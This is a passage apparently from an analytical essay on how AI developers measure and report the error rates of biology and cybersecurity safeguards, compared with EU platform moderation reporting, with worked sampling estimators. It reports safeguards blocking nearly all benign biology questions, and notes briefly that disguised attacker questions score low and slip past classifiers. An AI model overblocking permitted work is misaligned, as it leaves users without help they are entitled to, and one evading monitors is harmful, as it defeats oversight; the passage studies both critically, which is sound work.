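Both statements can be true because the 5% covers all sessions, including the many unrelated to biology. It also counts every trigger by classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so it must be based on use before the public release. Calculating it requires no reference labels, because correct and mistaken blocks both count as triggers.

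The hypothetical developer, with 3% of its sessions in biology, could block all of them and still report a figure under 5%. Outside testing found something similar in Fable 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

The 5% figure is still useful to people considering Fable for general office work, who need to know how often the weaker model will be used instead. Anthropic also disclosed that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively. But biologists reading the announcement needed the rate for biology, and the company described that rate only as "almost all" when it explained the launch two months later.

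### The 85% cut in August

In August, after rewriting the classifier's constitution, Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. The figure covers biology-related use "in our testing", and Anthropic did not give a starting rate, sample size or miss rate with it.

Without the starting rate, readers can't tell how much overblocking remains. An 85% reduction would bring a safeguard that blocked 20% of benign biology sessions down to 3%, which biologists would still find annoying, but it would bring one that blocked 2% down to 0.3%.

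If Fable 5 initially blocked close to 100% of biology queries, as "almost all" suggests, an 85% cut would leave it blocking about 15%. This estimate is rough because the starting rate may have been well below 100% for some kinds of question. In *fable5 classifier fpr*, an outside test from launch week, Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but only 8 of 15 college medicine questions. The remaining 15% would also include the dual-use research that Anthropic still means to block.

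The result also depends on which questions Anthropic tested. It may have replayed old conversations through the new classifier, written a fresh set of questions, or compared two groups of live users. Old conversations would date from when Fable blocked nearly everything, and many biologists had presumably stopped asking by then. Some would come back once the safeguards loosened. If biology use doubled, for example, a classifier that blocked 85% fewer of the same questions would reduce total fallbacks by only 70%.

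The more serious omission is the miss rate. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% or 80% of the time, which would mean the full-strength model now answers 1% or 20% of dangerous questions. Anthropic may well have measured this carefully. It could have published the recall before and after the change, or at least whether recall fell by more than a stated amount, without revealing any test questions.

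### What the cut meant for each product

A footnote to the August announcement reportedly gives the drop in all fallbacks, not just those for biology, across four products: Claude.ai (the chat service), Cowork (an agent for office tasks), Claude Code (a programming tool), and the API (through which other companies build on the model). If the figures are right, readers can use them to work out how much of the original blocking came from biology.

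The calculation assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and that other fallbacks didn't change. The percentage fall in total fallbacks is then 0.85 times biology's original share of them, so dividing the reported fall by 0.85 gives that share.

| Product | Reported fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before the update | Biology's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
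| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| API | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The first assumption is doubtful, because "about 85% across our product surfaces" could describe an average. Someone asking Claude.ai about a blood test has very different questions from a programmer analysing gene sequences in Claude Code, and the new rules may have helped one more than the other. Even without this assumption, if other fallbacks stayed the same, biology must have caused at least 67% of the original fallbacks on Claude.ai and at least 55% on Cowork, because biology fallbacks can't fall by more than 100%.

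This would mean the launch safeguards mainly affected ordinary people who wanted to talk about biology or health, at least on Claude.ai. It also means the 85% figure describes very few people's overall experience. A typical Claude Code user would have seen 17% fewer fallbacks, which is hard to notice, and most of the remaining ones probably concerned cybersecurity.

The API figure of 7% may also describe only the customers who had turned on automatic switching to another model. According to Anthropic's help centre, this feature is off by default on the API, and without it a blocked question can't produce a fallback. It would be safer to count every time a classifier stops Fable from answering, whatever happens next.

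These shares and the launch figure aren't enough to work out how many Claude.ai sessions had a biology fallback. The launch figure, that safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions, is an average over all products, and the rate on Claude.ai may have been well above it. The 79% is the share of Claude.ai fallbacks that concerned biology, and one session can contain several fallbacks. Multiplying the two figures gives up to about 4% of sessions, but this estimate is unreliable for both reasons. Anthropic would need to publish the share of sessions with a biology fallback separately for each product.

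### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

The 85% figure appeared again in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical or biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. A reader of both announcements could easily have concluded that Anthropic had cut fallbacks by 85% twice, for a total reduction of about 98%.

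The September figure probably describes the August improvement again, because Anthropic said in the Fable 5.1 system card that it was deploying the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Naming the safeguard version beside each percentage would have prevented the confusion.

Two accounts of the same release describe a 60% reduction differently. Anthropic said that its newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, while Axios described roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interventions per session for some users. Anthropic's figure covers only mistaken blocks, while Axios's covers all blocks. The difference hardly matters for the invented developer if all 9,000 wrong blocks count as false positives, because removing 60% of them would reduce total blocks by 57%. If only its 2,000 unintended misfires count, a 60% cut would reduce total blocks by just 13%.

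In that system card, Anthropic examined its cybersecurity safeguards in more depth than its biology safeguards. It devoted separate sections to how well the cyber safeguards cover harmful requests, how they treat searches for software vulnerabilities, and how they affect defensive programming. The card has no such sections for biology, and its biology coverage is mostly about what the model can do. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic's method for counting wrongly blocked cybersecurity sessions should work for biology too. One possible reason is that benign and dangerous biology are harder to tell apart, which would make the labels less reliable. That would be a reason to publish the biology figure with a wide margin of error.

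Anthropic's next new biology figure came in November with Fable 5.2. Compared with Fable 5.1, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks overall, 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figures this time came from early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, with no mention of the API. Anthropic said the new safeguards were as robust as the old ones, but it again gave no underblocking rate.

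These three percentages contain a hint about the mix of blocks. If every block concerned either cybersecurity or biology, and biology's share under Fable 5.1 was *b*, then

0.40*b* + 0.60(1 − *b*) = 0.55

which gives *b* = 25%. The answer is sensitive to rounding. If "about 55%" stands for anything between 52.5% and 57.5%, biology's share could be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%, and blocks for other reasons would change it further. Still, a share of about a quarter is plausible beside the August reconstruction, in which biology accounted for between 4% and 36% of the remaining fallbacks on the same three products.

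If the two biology cuts are combined, about 15 of every 100 biology fallbacks at the launch of Fable 5 would remain after August and about 9 after November, a total fall of 91%. This estimate assumes that Fable 5.1 used the updated August safeguards and that both tests used similar questions. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but Anthropic hasn't published a single series that would confirm them.

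A 91% fall would be a large improvement for people with questions about their health or coursework. It would help professionals much less, because Fable 5.2 still sends most biology research tasks to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures compared

The older disclosures are more useful for judging a safeguard, even though the systems they describe are out of date. The 2025 figures include absolute values, such as a recall of 0.838 or a false-positive rate of 26.05%, which another developer could try to match. The 2026 biology figures for Fable are mostly changes relative to an unpublished baseline. Reporting only relative changes favors a company that starts with a very broad safeguard, because it can report impressive reductions for several releases in a row, over one that was careful from the start and has little to announce.

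The easiest way to improve reporting on Fable's biology safeguards would be to publish the two counts behind each percentage. Anthropic must have counted biology fallbacks before and after the August update to calculate the 85% figure, and dividing those counts by the number of biology queries in the test would give the rates. Measuring recall would take more work, because someone has to assemble and label dangerous questions, but Anthropic already runs some check of this kind before it releases a new classifier.

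| Disclosure | Event counted | Population | Reference label | Published result | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | Added refusals; blocked exam questions | Claude.ai traffic; chemistry exams | None for traffic; exam questions treated as benign | 0.38 points more refusals; 1.50% on MMLU and 26.05% on GPQA; over 95% of automated attacks refused | Nothing specific to biology |
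| OpenAI, July 2025 | Flags by the reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases | Presumably OpenAI's own taxonomy | Recall 0.838; precision 0.647 | The mix of harmful and benign cases, needed for a false-positive rate |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Sessions in which any safeguard triggered | All Fable 5 sessions | None | Less than 5% | A separate rate for biology |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Biology-related fallbacks | Anthropic's own testing across products | None for the total | About 85% fewer | Starting rate, sample and miss rate |
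| Help Net Security on Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Biology blocks | Early testing on three products | None for the total | About 40% fewer than Fable 5.1 | Starting rate and miss rate |

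## What content platforms report about moderation errors

Social media companies have reported on their moderation for far longer than AI developers have reported on biology safeguards, and European Union law now requires them to state error rates. Their reports are the closest model for AI developers to follow, but several platforms have filled in the same official form with figures that measure quite different things.

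### The Santa Clara Principles

In May 2018, a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics launched the Santa Clara Principles. In their launch statement, which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2018) reproduced, they asked companies for comprehensive numbers on the posts they remove, clear notice to affected users and a robust appeals process.

Twelve major companies, including Apple, Facebook and Google, endorsed the principles, but only Reddit had implemented them in full when the coalition consulted on a revision, according to the Santa Clara Principles consultation report.

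The 2021 version of the Santa Clara Principles is much more specific about which numbers companies should report. These include how many posts and accounts they acted against, how many users appealed, how many appeals succeeded, and how many wrongful removals they reversed without an appeal. For automated systems, companies should also publish "confidence/accuracy/success rates", including changes over time and differences between languages and types of content. The Principles don't define these terms, so a company could comply by publishing precision, a false-positive rate or a measure of its own.

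Other parts of the text would be hard to apply to biology safeguards. Under these, companies should publish detailed rules with examples of permitted and prohibited content, along with the key criteria their automated systems use. When they remove a post, they should tell the user which clause it violated. A biology safeguard that did this would reveal a little about where its boundary lies each time it blocked a request.

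However, the coalition allowed exceptions to the notice requirement for spam, phishing and malware, if a company states them openly in its rules. Presumably this is because a spammer could learn from each notice how to write the next message. An AI developer could make the same argument for not explaining individual biology blocks. But the exceptions cover only notices, so they would not justify withholding totals, appeal results or accuracy rates.

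### What EU law requires

The coalition warned that the principles were "not a template for regulation", but the EU's Digital Services Act addresses many of the same issues. Since February 2024, online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines have had to report on their moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Most small firms are exempt.

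Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that use automated moderation to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems. Article 42 also requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to report every six months, break the accuracy figures down by each official EU language, and describe the staff who work on moderation.

Early reports varied widely in format, so the European Commission introduced compulsory templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Since July 2025, companies have had to report the precision, recall and accuracy of their automated systems. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions, both removals and non-removals, that were correct. Companies must also describe how they calculated the figures. They may add others, and the Commission lists the false-positive rate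 and the false discovery rate as examples.

The instructions' request for the recall of "automatically removed content" is awkward because recall depends on the violating content that a system failed to remove. A company could reasonably read it as a request for the share of its removals that machines handled, which measures automation, not error.

Some of the less prominent rules would suit AI developers well. A company must disclose any change in method that alters its reported numbers. If it corrects a report, it must clearly mark the new version and keep every version public for at least five years. For example, Snap, which owns Snapchat, released its report for the second half of 2025 in February and replaced it in April with Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). If Anthropic had followed similar rules, readers would have known whether the 85% figure in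 September described a new improvement or the one from August.

### Three numbers with several meanings

The first reports under the new templates appeared in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the error rates of eight large platforms. Most of the rates look excellent, but they look stranger when compared with each other.

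If precision, recall and accuracy all describe the same set of items, a reader can work out what share of that set broke the rules. Every error is either a miss or a wrong removal. When a share *h* of the items is violating, misses make up *h* × (1 − recall) of the set, and wrong removals make up *h* × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Together these must equal 1 − accuracy, which gives

*h* = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

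The last column of this table applies the formula to five of the platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

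Facebook's figures are consistent with a set in which violations are rare, as they are among ordinary posts. Its systems missed nearly half of the violating items, but their accuracy still rounded to 100% because almost all the items were harmless and the systems left them alone. YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% is even less informative, because a system that removed nothing would have scored the same if 1.1% of the items were violating. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it probably used an unusual definition, especially since it reported 99.96% for ads.

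TikTok seems to have measured something else. According to Social Media Today, the company said that its automated systems handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". These figures match the recall and precision in the table. A wrong removal here is therefore an automated decision that a later check failed to confirm. A "miss" is apparently a violating item that a human had to handle, so a violating video that nobody detected wouldn't be counted.

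The implied violating share of 96% supports this reading. TikTok removed only about 0.5% of uploads worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, so the set can't be a sample of ordinary uploads. It could easily consist of content TikTok had already decided to examine.

Snapchat's figures of 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy can't all describe the same set of items. If 100 items violate the rules, 95% recall means the system catches 95 of them, and 94% precision means it also removes about six harmless items. If the set contained nothing else, 95 of the 106 decisions would be correct, or about 90%. Adding harmless items that the system correctly ignored would only raise the accuracy, so it couldn't be as low as 84%. Snap may have averaged the results of several classifiers, which can produce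 combinations like this without any individual figure being wrong.

Definitions also seem to have changed. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Six months later, the company's accuracy under the template was 91.8%. This implies about a tenfold rise in the error rate, most likely because TikTok changed what it counted. The first figure appeared alongside a total of 27.8 million removed items, while the next report included nearly 259 million moderation actions that TikTok took on its own initiative.

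AI developers could avoid most of this confusion by publishing the four counts behind the ratios, or estimates of them. Readers could then calculate any rate they needed, and a contradiction like Snapchat's would be obvious. Publishing even one more ratio can help. If OpenAI had published its reasoning monitor's accuracy alongside precision and recall, readers could have used the formula above to work out the missing mix of test cases and then the false-positive rate.

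### Checking the reports against a public database

EU law lets outsiders check a platform's reported moderation totals against a public database. Whenever a platform removes or restricts a post, it must send the user a statement of reasons and submit an anonymised record to the database. The totals in its report should therefore roughly match the database records, and the European Commission has aligned the categories in the two so that anyone can compare them.

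Trujillo and colleagues analysed 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The totals often did not match for actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules.

| Platform | Actions in the company's report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
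| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |

YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions in its own report as it sent to the database. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't label any of their statements in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its statements as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made practically all of those decisions on the day the content appeared.

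The companies also struggled with the requirement to report accuracy by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. An AI developer asked to report its biology safeguards' error rates by profession might similarly say that it doesn't know the professions of its unverified users.

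Researchers disagree about how suspicious such mismatches are. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram, treats inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting or governance failures. Trujillo and colleagues suggest instead that different teams produce the two sets of figures and interpret the rules differently. This seems especially plausible for X, which received the lowest score for its database records and one of the highest for its report. Trujillo and colleagues also note that *Automated Transparency* (2024), by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, had already found records to be vague, with platforms using broad, generic categories to explain their decisions.

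Comparing totals can show that 30 million actions are missing, but not whether those actions were mistakes, because the database contains no independent judgement of each decision. Zornetta (2026) points out that platforms' reports have long been criticised as public relations tools. The Act therefore also requires independent audits.

A biology developer could still copy the easier check by publishing a monthly total alongside an anonymised log that gives only the product, month and type of each block. If the two disagreed, readers would know the counting was wrong before they relied on any error rate.

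### Prevalence as an estimate of underblocking

Removal counts don't cover the harmful posts that stayed up. Meta and YouTube estimate how often users see such posts in broadly the same way. Each company samples views, asks reviewers whether the content broke its rules, and reports the violating share of all views. Meta calls this figure prevalence, and YouTube calls its similar figure the violative view rate. The templates now call for a measure of exposure from every company, and the Commission suggests this kind of percentage.

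Criminologists face a related problem with crimes that nobody reports to the police, so they survey victims. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that platforms have an easier task because they can observe all the activity on their own services. AI developers that keep conversation logs are in the same position.

For a biology safeguard, the equivalent would be the share of sessions in which the model gave an answer it should have withheld. The hypothetical developer's model did so in 60 of 10,000,000 sessions, or six per million. This figure measures how much dangerous help the model gave.

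Prevalence alone does not show how well the safeguard works, because it also depends on how many sessions warrant blocking. Suppose that number doubles the next month from 600 to 1,200, while recall improves from 90% to 95%. The safeguard again misses 60 sessions, so prevalence stays at six per million even though the safeguard has improved. Likewise, a fall in dangerous requests could hide a worse classifier. To calculate recall, readers also need an estimate of the number of correct blocks, which a developer should publish alongside prevalence.

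Counting views makes sense for social media, because a hateful video with a million viewers probably does more harm than one with ten. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and in biology the harm depends much more on what the answer contains and what that reader can do with it. A single detailed answer could therefore do more harm than the other 59 misses combined. A prevalence figure for a biology safeguard would be more useful if the developer sorted the misses into a few levels of severity.

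The estimate would also be harder to produce, because only about one in 4,800 of the biology sessions that the invented developer answered was a miss. Reviewers reading those sessions at random would spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations.

### Appeals and reversals

The most widely available evidence of overblocking comes from appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. This is strong evidence that platforms make many mistakes, but it doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong.

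Dividing reversals by removals gives a much lower number. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million of them after further review, or 4.8%. The true share of wrongful removals could easily be higher, because many people whose harmless videos were removed won't have complained.

The true error rate lies between the two percentages if reviewers judge appeals correctly and users with a good case are more likely to appeal than others. Both assumptions could fail for biology. Suppose 2% of the invented developer's 9,000 wrongly blocked sessions lead to an appeal, but 10% of the 540 correctly blocked sessions do, because many of those sessions come from vaccine researchers whose work depends on an answer.

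| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 180 / 234 | 77% |
| Successful appeals as a share of blocks | 180 / 9,540 | 1.9% |
| Actual false discovery rate | 9,000 / 9,540 | 94.3% |

The actual rate lies outside the supposed limits. The result also depends on the reviewers' standard. If they follow the developer's policy, they will uphold every block in the safety margin, which accounts for 7,000 of the 9,000 wrong blocks. Only about 40 of the 234 appeals (17%) would then succeed, and the developer could present this as evidence that its safeguard is usually right.

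Independent reviewers solve the problem of standards, but they still see only the decisions that users dispute. Under the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to an out-of-court body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These disputes are very few compared with the hundreds of millions of decisions that platforms make, and they come from people persistent enough to pursue them.

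More than three-quarters of the early decisions by Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, went against the platforms, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. But the centre also ruled for the user when a platform failed to send it the disputed content, so some of its rulings aren't judgements about content. Such a ruling shows that the platform didn't cooperate, which isn't a moderation error.

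Appeals can also provide evidence of underblocking, because people may challenge a decision to leave a post up. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

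The number of appeals depends partly on how easy a company makes it to appeal, so a company with a confusing appeal form could look more accurate than one with a good form to readers who count only successful appeals. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions falls short of the law.

Appeal figures are probably most useful as a warning sign. Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million. The number of appeals barely changed, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra removals were wrong. If an AI developer saw the same pattern after retraining a biology classifier, it would have good reason to examine the new blocks, even though it couldn't calculate the error rate from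 the appeals.

A group of experts commissioned by Facebook recommended in 2019 that the company publish reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy. The group also asked for precision and recall. Facebook objected that ambiguous cases would complicate these metrics, although Davy says Facebook already used them internally. AI developers could raise the same objection about dual-use biology, and it would have some merit. But they can handle ambiguous cases by publishing two rates, as in the example of the sessions on which the invented panel split.

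### What carries over to biology safeguards

The numerical parts of platform reports would also work well for AI biology safeguards. These are precision and recall, a measure of exposure, appeal results and marked corrections, and a developer can publish them all without revealing its criteria. But AI developers work under quite different conditions from platforms, which makes the same numbers harder to produce and easier to misread.

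Platforms publish their rules, so a user can argue that a harmless photograph doesn't break them, and an outside body can check that argument against the rules. A biologist who appeals a fallback has no published criteria to cite, and an independent reviewer would need either confidential access to the criteria or their own standard.

Much of the disputed content on social media is public. When a platform leaves hate speech online, anyone who sees it can report it, and researchers can collect examples. A chatbot's dangerous answer appears in a private conversation, and the only person who sees it has no reason to report it. Platforms therefore receive a steady supply of reports about harmful content they missed, while an AI developer has to find nearly all of its misses itself.

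Harmful posts are also far more common than dangerous biology sessions. TikTok removes about one upload in 200. In the invented developer's traffic, only one session in about 16,700 warrants blocking, and even within biology it is one in 500. A platform's precision is therefore an unfair target for a biology safeguard, where 10% might be a respectable result even if it would be unacceptable on a social network. To match TikTok's 97.6% while still catching 90% of dangerous sessions, the developer would have to cut its false-positive rate on benign biology from 3% to about 0.004%, or one session in 22,500.

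The last difference is that a platform can still fix a mistake later by restoring the post, though the author loses some time and some of the audience. A scientist whose question triggers a fallback needs an answer while she is working on the problem. If an appeal takes two days, she will probably have rephrased the question, accepted the weaker model's answer or moved to a competitor by then, so she has little reason to appeal. A low number of appeals could therefore mean that a safeguard rarely makes mistakes, or that frustrated users left without appealing.

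A developer could look for those people by comparing how many biology users return within a month of a wrongful block with how many similar users return after an ordinary session. If 60% of the first group and 80% of the second came back, the blocks may have driven away about a fifth of the people they affected. Differences between the groups could explain part of the gap, since professionals are more likely to be blocked and may also find it easier to switch. But the comparison would at least include people who never file a complaint.

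## Estimating both error rates from live traffic

A developer that keeps its conversation logs can estimate error rates without waiting for complaints. It can draw sessions at random, have experts label them, and scale the results up to all its traffic. This works well for overblocking but much less well for underblocking, because dangerous sessions are so rare among the ones a safeguard allows that experts could read several thousand and find none.

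### Drawing and labelling the samples

Before sampling, the developer should choose one version of the model, classifier, threshold and policy, and use only the sessions that version handled. If any of these is updated during the month, the sessions before and after the update need separate samples. The developer should also fix the sample sizes before anyone starts reading the sessions. People who evaluate their own document searches have a perverse incentive to take small samples, Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, a study of how to measure such searches, because a small sample is less likely to contain something they missed.

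The developer then takes separate random samples of blocked and allowed sessions. A single sample of 6,000 biology sessions would include only about 190 blocked ones, so the invented developer draws 1,000 of its 9,540 blocked sessions and 5,000 of its 290,460 allowed biology sessions.

Two biologists label every session independently, without knowing the safeguard's decision. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021), a critique of how lawyers search for relevant documents, compares reviewers who know the earlier decision to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his questioner. Grossman and Cormack argue that nobody can put a limit on the resulting error. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked an AI judge against human labels, but the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

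It is hard to hide a biology safeguard's decisions from the experts reviewing them, because a blocked session ends in a refusal or a weaker model's answer, which reveals the decision. The developer could remove that ending, have the full-strength model write the missing answer in a secure setting, and shuffle the blocked and allowed sessions together. The experts need the full-strength model's answer anyway to judge whether it is safe to give to a stranger.

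When the two experts disagree, a third decides. Grossman and Cormack estimate that one expert, scored against another's independent labels, would typically reach about 65% recall and 65% precision, and that a majority vote of three might reach 75% on both. Their figures are for legal documents, and biologists may agree more or less often than lawyers do.

OpenAI had biology experts label every example in its reasoning monitor's test by hand and "cross calibrated" the labels, while it scored its topic classifier against synthetic labels. An agreement rate helps readers judge labels like these, but it is far more informative if the developer calculates it over only the sessions that at least one reviewer marked as harmful. Suppose each of two reviewers marks six of the 5,000 allowed sessions as harmful, and only one session is on both lists. They agree on 99.8% of all sessions but on only one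 of the 11 that either marked as harmful.

### From labels to rates

Suppose the experts decide that the safeguard was right to block 57 of the 1,000 blocked sessions and should have blocked one of the 5,000 allowed sessions. To scale these counts up, let *B* be the number of blocked sessions, *b* the number sampled, and *x* the number of those that the safeguard was right to block. Let *A* be the number of allowed sessions, *a* the number sampled, and *y* the number of those that the safeguard should have blocked.

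| Quantity | Estimator | Invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks, *C* | *B* × *x* / *b* | 9,540 × 57 / 1,000 = 544 |
| Misses, *M* | *A* × *y* / *a* | 290,460 × 1 / 5,000 = 58 |
| False discovery rate | 1 − *x* / *b* | 94.3% |
| False-positive rate | (*B* − *C*) / (*B* − *C* + *A* − *M*) | 8,996 / 299,398 = 3.0% |
| Recall | *C* / (*C* + *M*) | 544 / 602 = 90% |

The scaling matters because the developer sampled blocked sessions at a much higher rate than allowed ones. If it pooled its 6,000 labels without scaling, it would count 57 correct blocks and one miss, and report a recall of 98%. It would also report a false-positive rate of 16%, about five times too high.

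The overblocking estimates are precise. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is about 1.4 percentage points. The false discovery rate is therefore between about 93% and 96%. The false-positive rate has an even narrower range, between about 2.96% and 3.05%, because the number of misses barely changes its denominator.

The same labels give a less precise estimate of the number of correct blocks, because the experts found only 57 of them. The true total could be between about 410 and 680, so recall is uncertain even before anyone looks at the allowed sessions. The developer could remove this part of the uncertainty by labeling all 9,540 blocked sessions, if it had the money.

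### Too few misses to count

Only 60 of the 290,460 allowed biology sessions should have been blocked, so a random sample of 5,000 contains about one on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 60/290,460)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 36%. In that case, the estimates are zero misses and 100% recall. Webber warns of the same problem in searches that leave few relevant documents behind.

By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in *n* random cases, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because the probability that an event with rate *r* never occurs in *n* cases is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If no misses are found in 5,000 sessions, the miss rate could therefore still be as high as 0.06%, or about 174 misses among all the allowed biology sessions. With 540 correct blocks, recall could be as low as 76%.

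The developer might also find one or more misses by luck. The table uses the true figure of 540 correct blocks so that it shows only the uncertainty from the allowed sessions.

| Misses found in 5,000 | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Upper limit on misses (95%) | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% | 174 | 76% |
| 1 | 37% | 58 | 90% | 276 | 66% |
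| 2 | 19% | 116 | 82% | 366 | 60% |

All three rows describe the same safeguard in the same month. A developer that published only the estimate could report a perfect safeguard one month and a mediocre one the next, even though nothing had changed. The lower limits in the last column vary less and are harder to misuse.

To estimate recall to within about five points, the two experts would each have to read roughly 50,000 allowed sessions. At three minutes per reading, that would take about 5,000 hours in total, compared with 100 hours for the 1,000 blocked sessions.

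Lawyers have run into this problem too. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate the relevant share of the unreviewed documents to within two percentage points. For the invented developer, two points would be about 5,800 sessions, nearly a hundred times the true number of misses. The rule of three gives a tighter bound, but finding no misses in 2,399 sessions would still allow for up to 363 misses and a recall as low as 60%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that samples of this size can expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

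Calculating an interval for recall also takes care, because recall is a ratio of two uncertain totals. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 documents sampled from each side, the true recall is 25% but the estimates average 31%. He recommends simulating many plausible pairs of totals, calculating recall for each, and reporting the middle 95% of the results. For the invented developer, which found one miss, this gives a range from about two-thirds to 99%.

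These calculations also assume that the sampled sessions are independent. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, tested a program that screens genome-editing plans, and it refused none of 288 legitimate ones. If the plans count as independent, the upper limit on the true refusal rate is about 1%. But the researchers built the plans from three templates, and if only the templates count as independent, the limit rises to 63%. A developer that reads 20 sessions from each of 250 users has a milder version of this problem and should calculate its intervals by resampling whole users instead of single sessions.

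### Sampling by classifier score

The developer can find more misses with the same number of labels if it looks where they are likely to be. The classifier gives each session a score, and many misses probably score just below the threshold. The developer can therefore divide the allowed sessions into groups by score, called strata, and sample the high-scoring group more heavily. The estimated total is the sum over the groups, where *s* marks each group:

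*M* = Σ *Aₛ* × *yₛ* / *aₛ*

Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring allowed sessions contain 45 of the 60 misses, and the developer divides its 5,000 labels between the two groups.

| Group | Allowed sessions | True misses | Labels | Misses the experts should find | Upper limit if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 45 | 2,000 | 9 | 15 |
| Everything else | 280,460 | 15 | 3,000 | 0.16 | 280 |

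The experts now find about nine misses instead of one. The developer can learn from them what kinds of question get through, which may be more useful than the estimate. The standard error of the estimated total falls from about 59 misses to about 40, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from the low-scoring group.

However, the guarantee gets worse. The experts will probably find no misses in their sample of 3,000 low-scoring sessions, but there could still be as many as 280 among all the low-scoring sessions. With the 45 near the threshold, recall could be as low as 62%, compared with 76% after a simple sample in which the experts found none. The low-scoring group also matters most for security, because an attacker who disguises a question successfully gets a low score.

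A second, independent signal would help more than the safeguard's own score. Anthropic said in 2025 that it uses more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks, and a developer could treat the sessions they flag as a separate group. The best second signal makes different mistakes from the first. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe reading the model's internal activations agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers did with each other.

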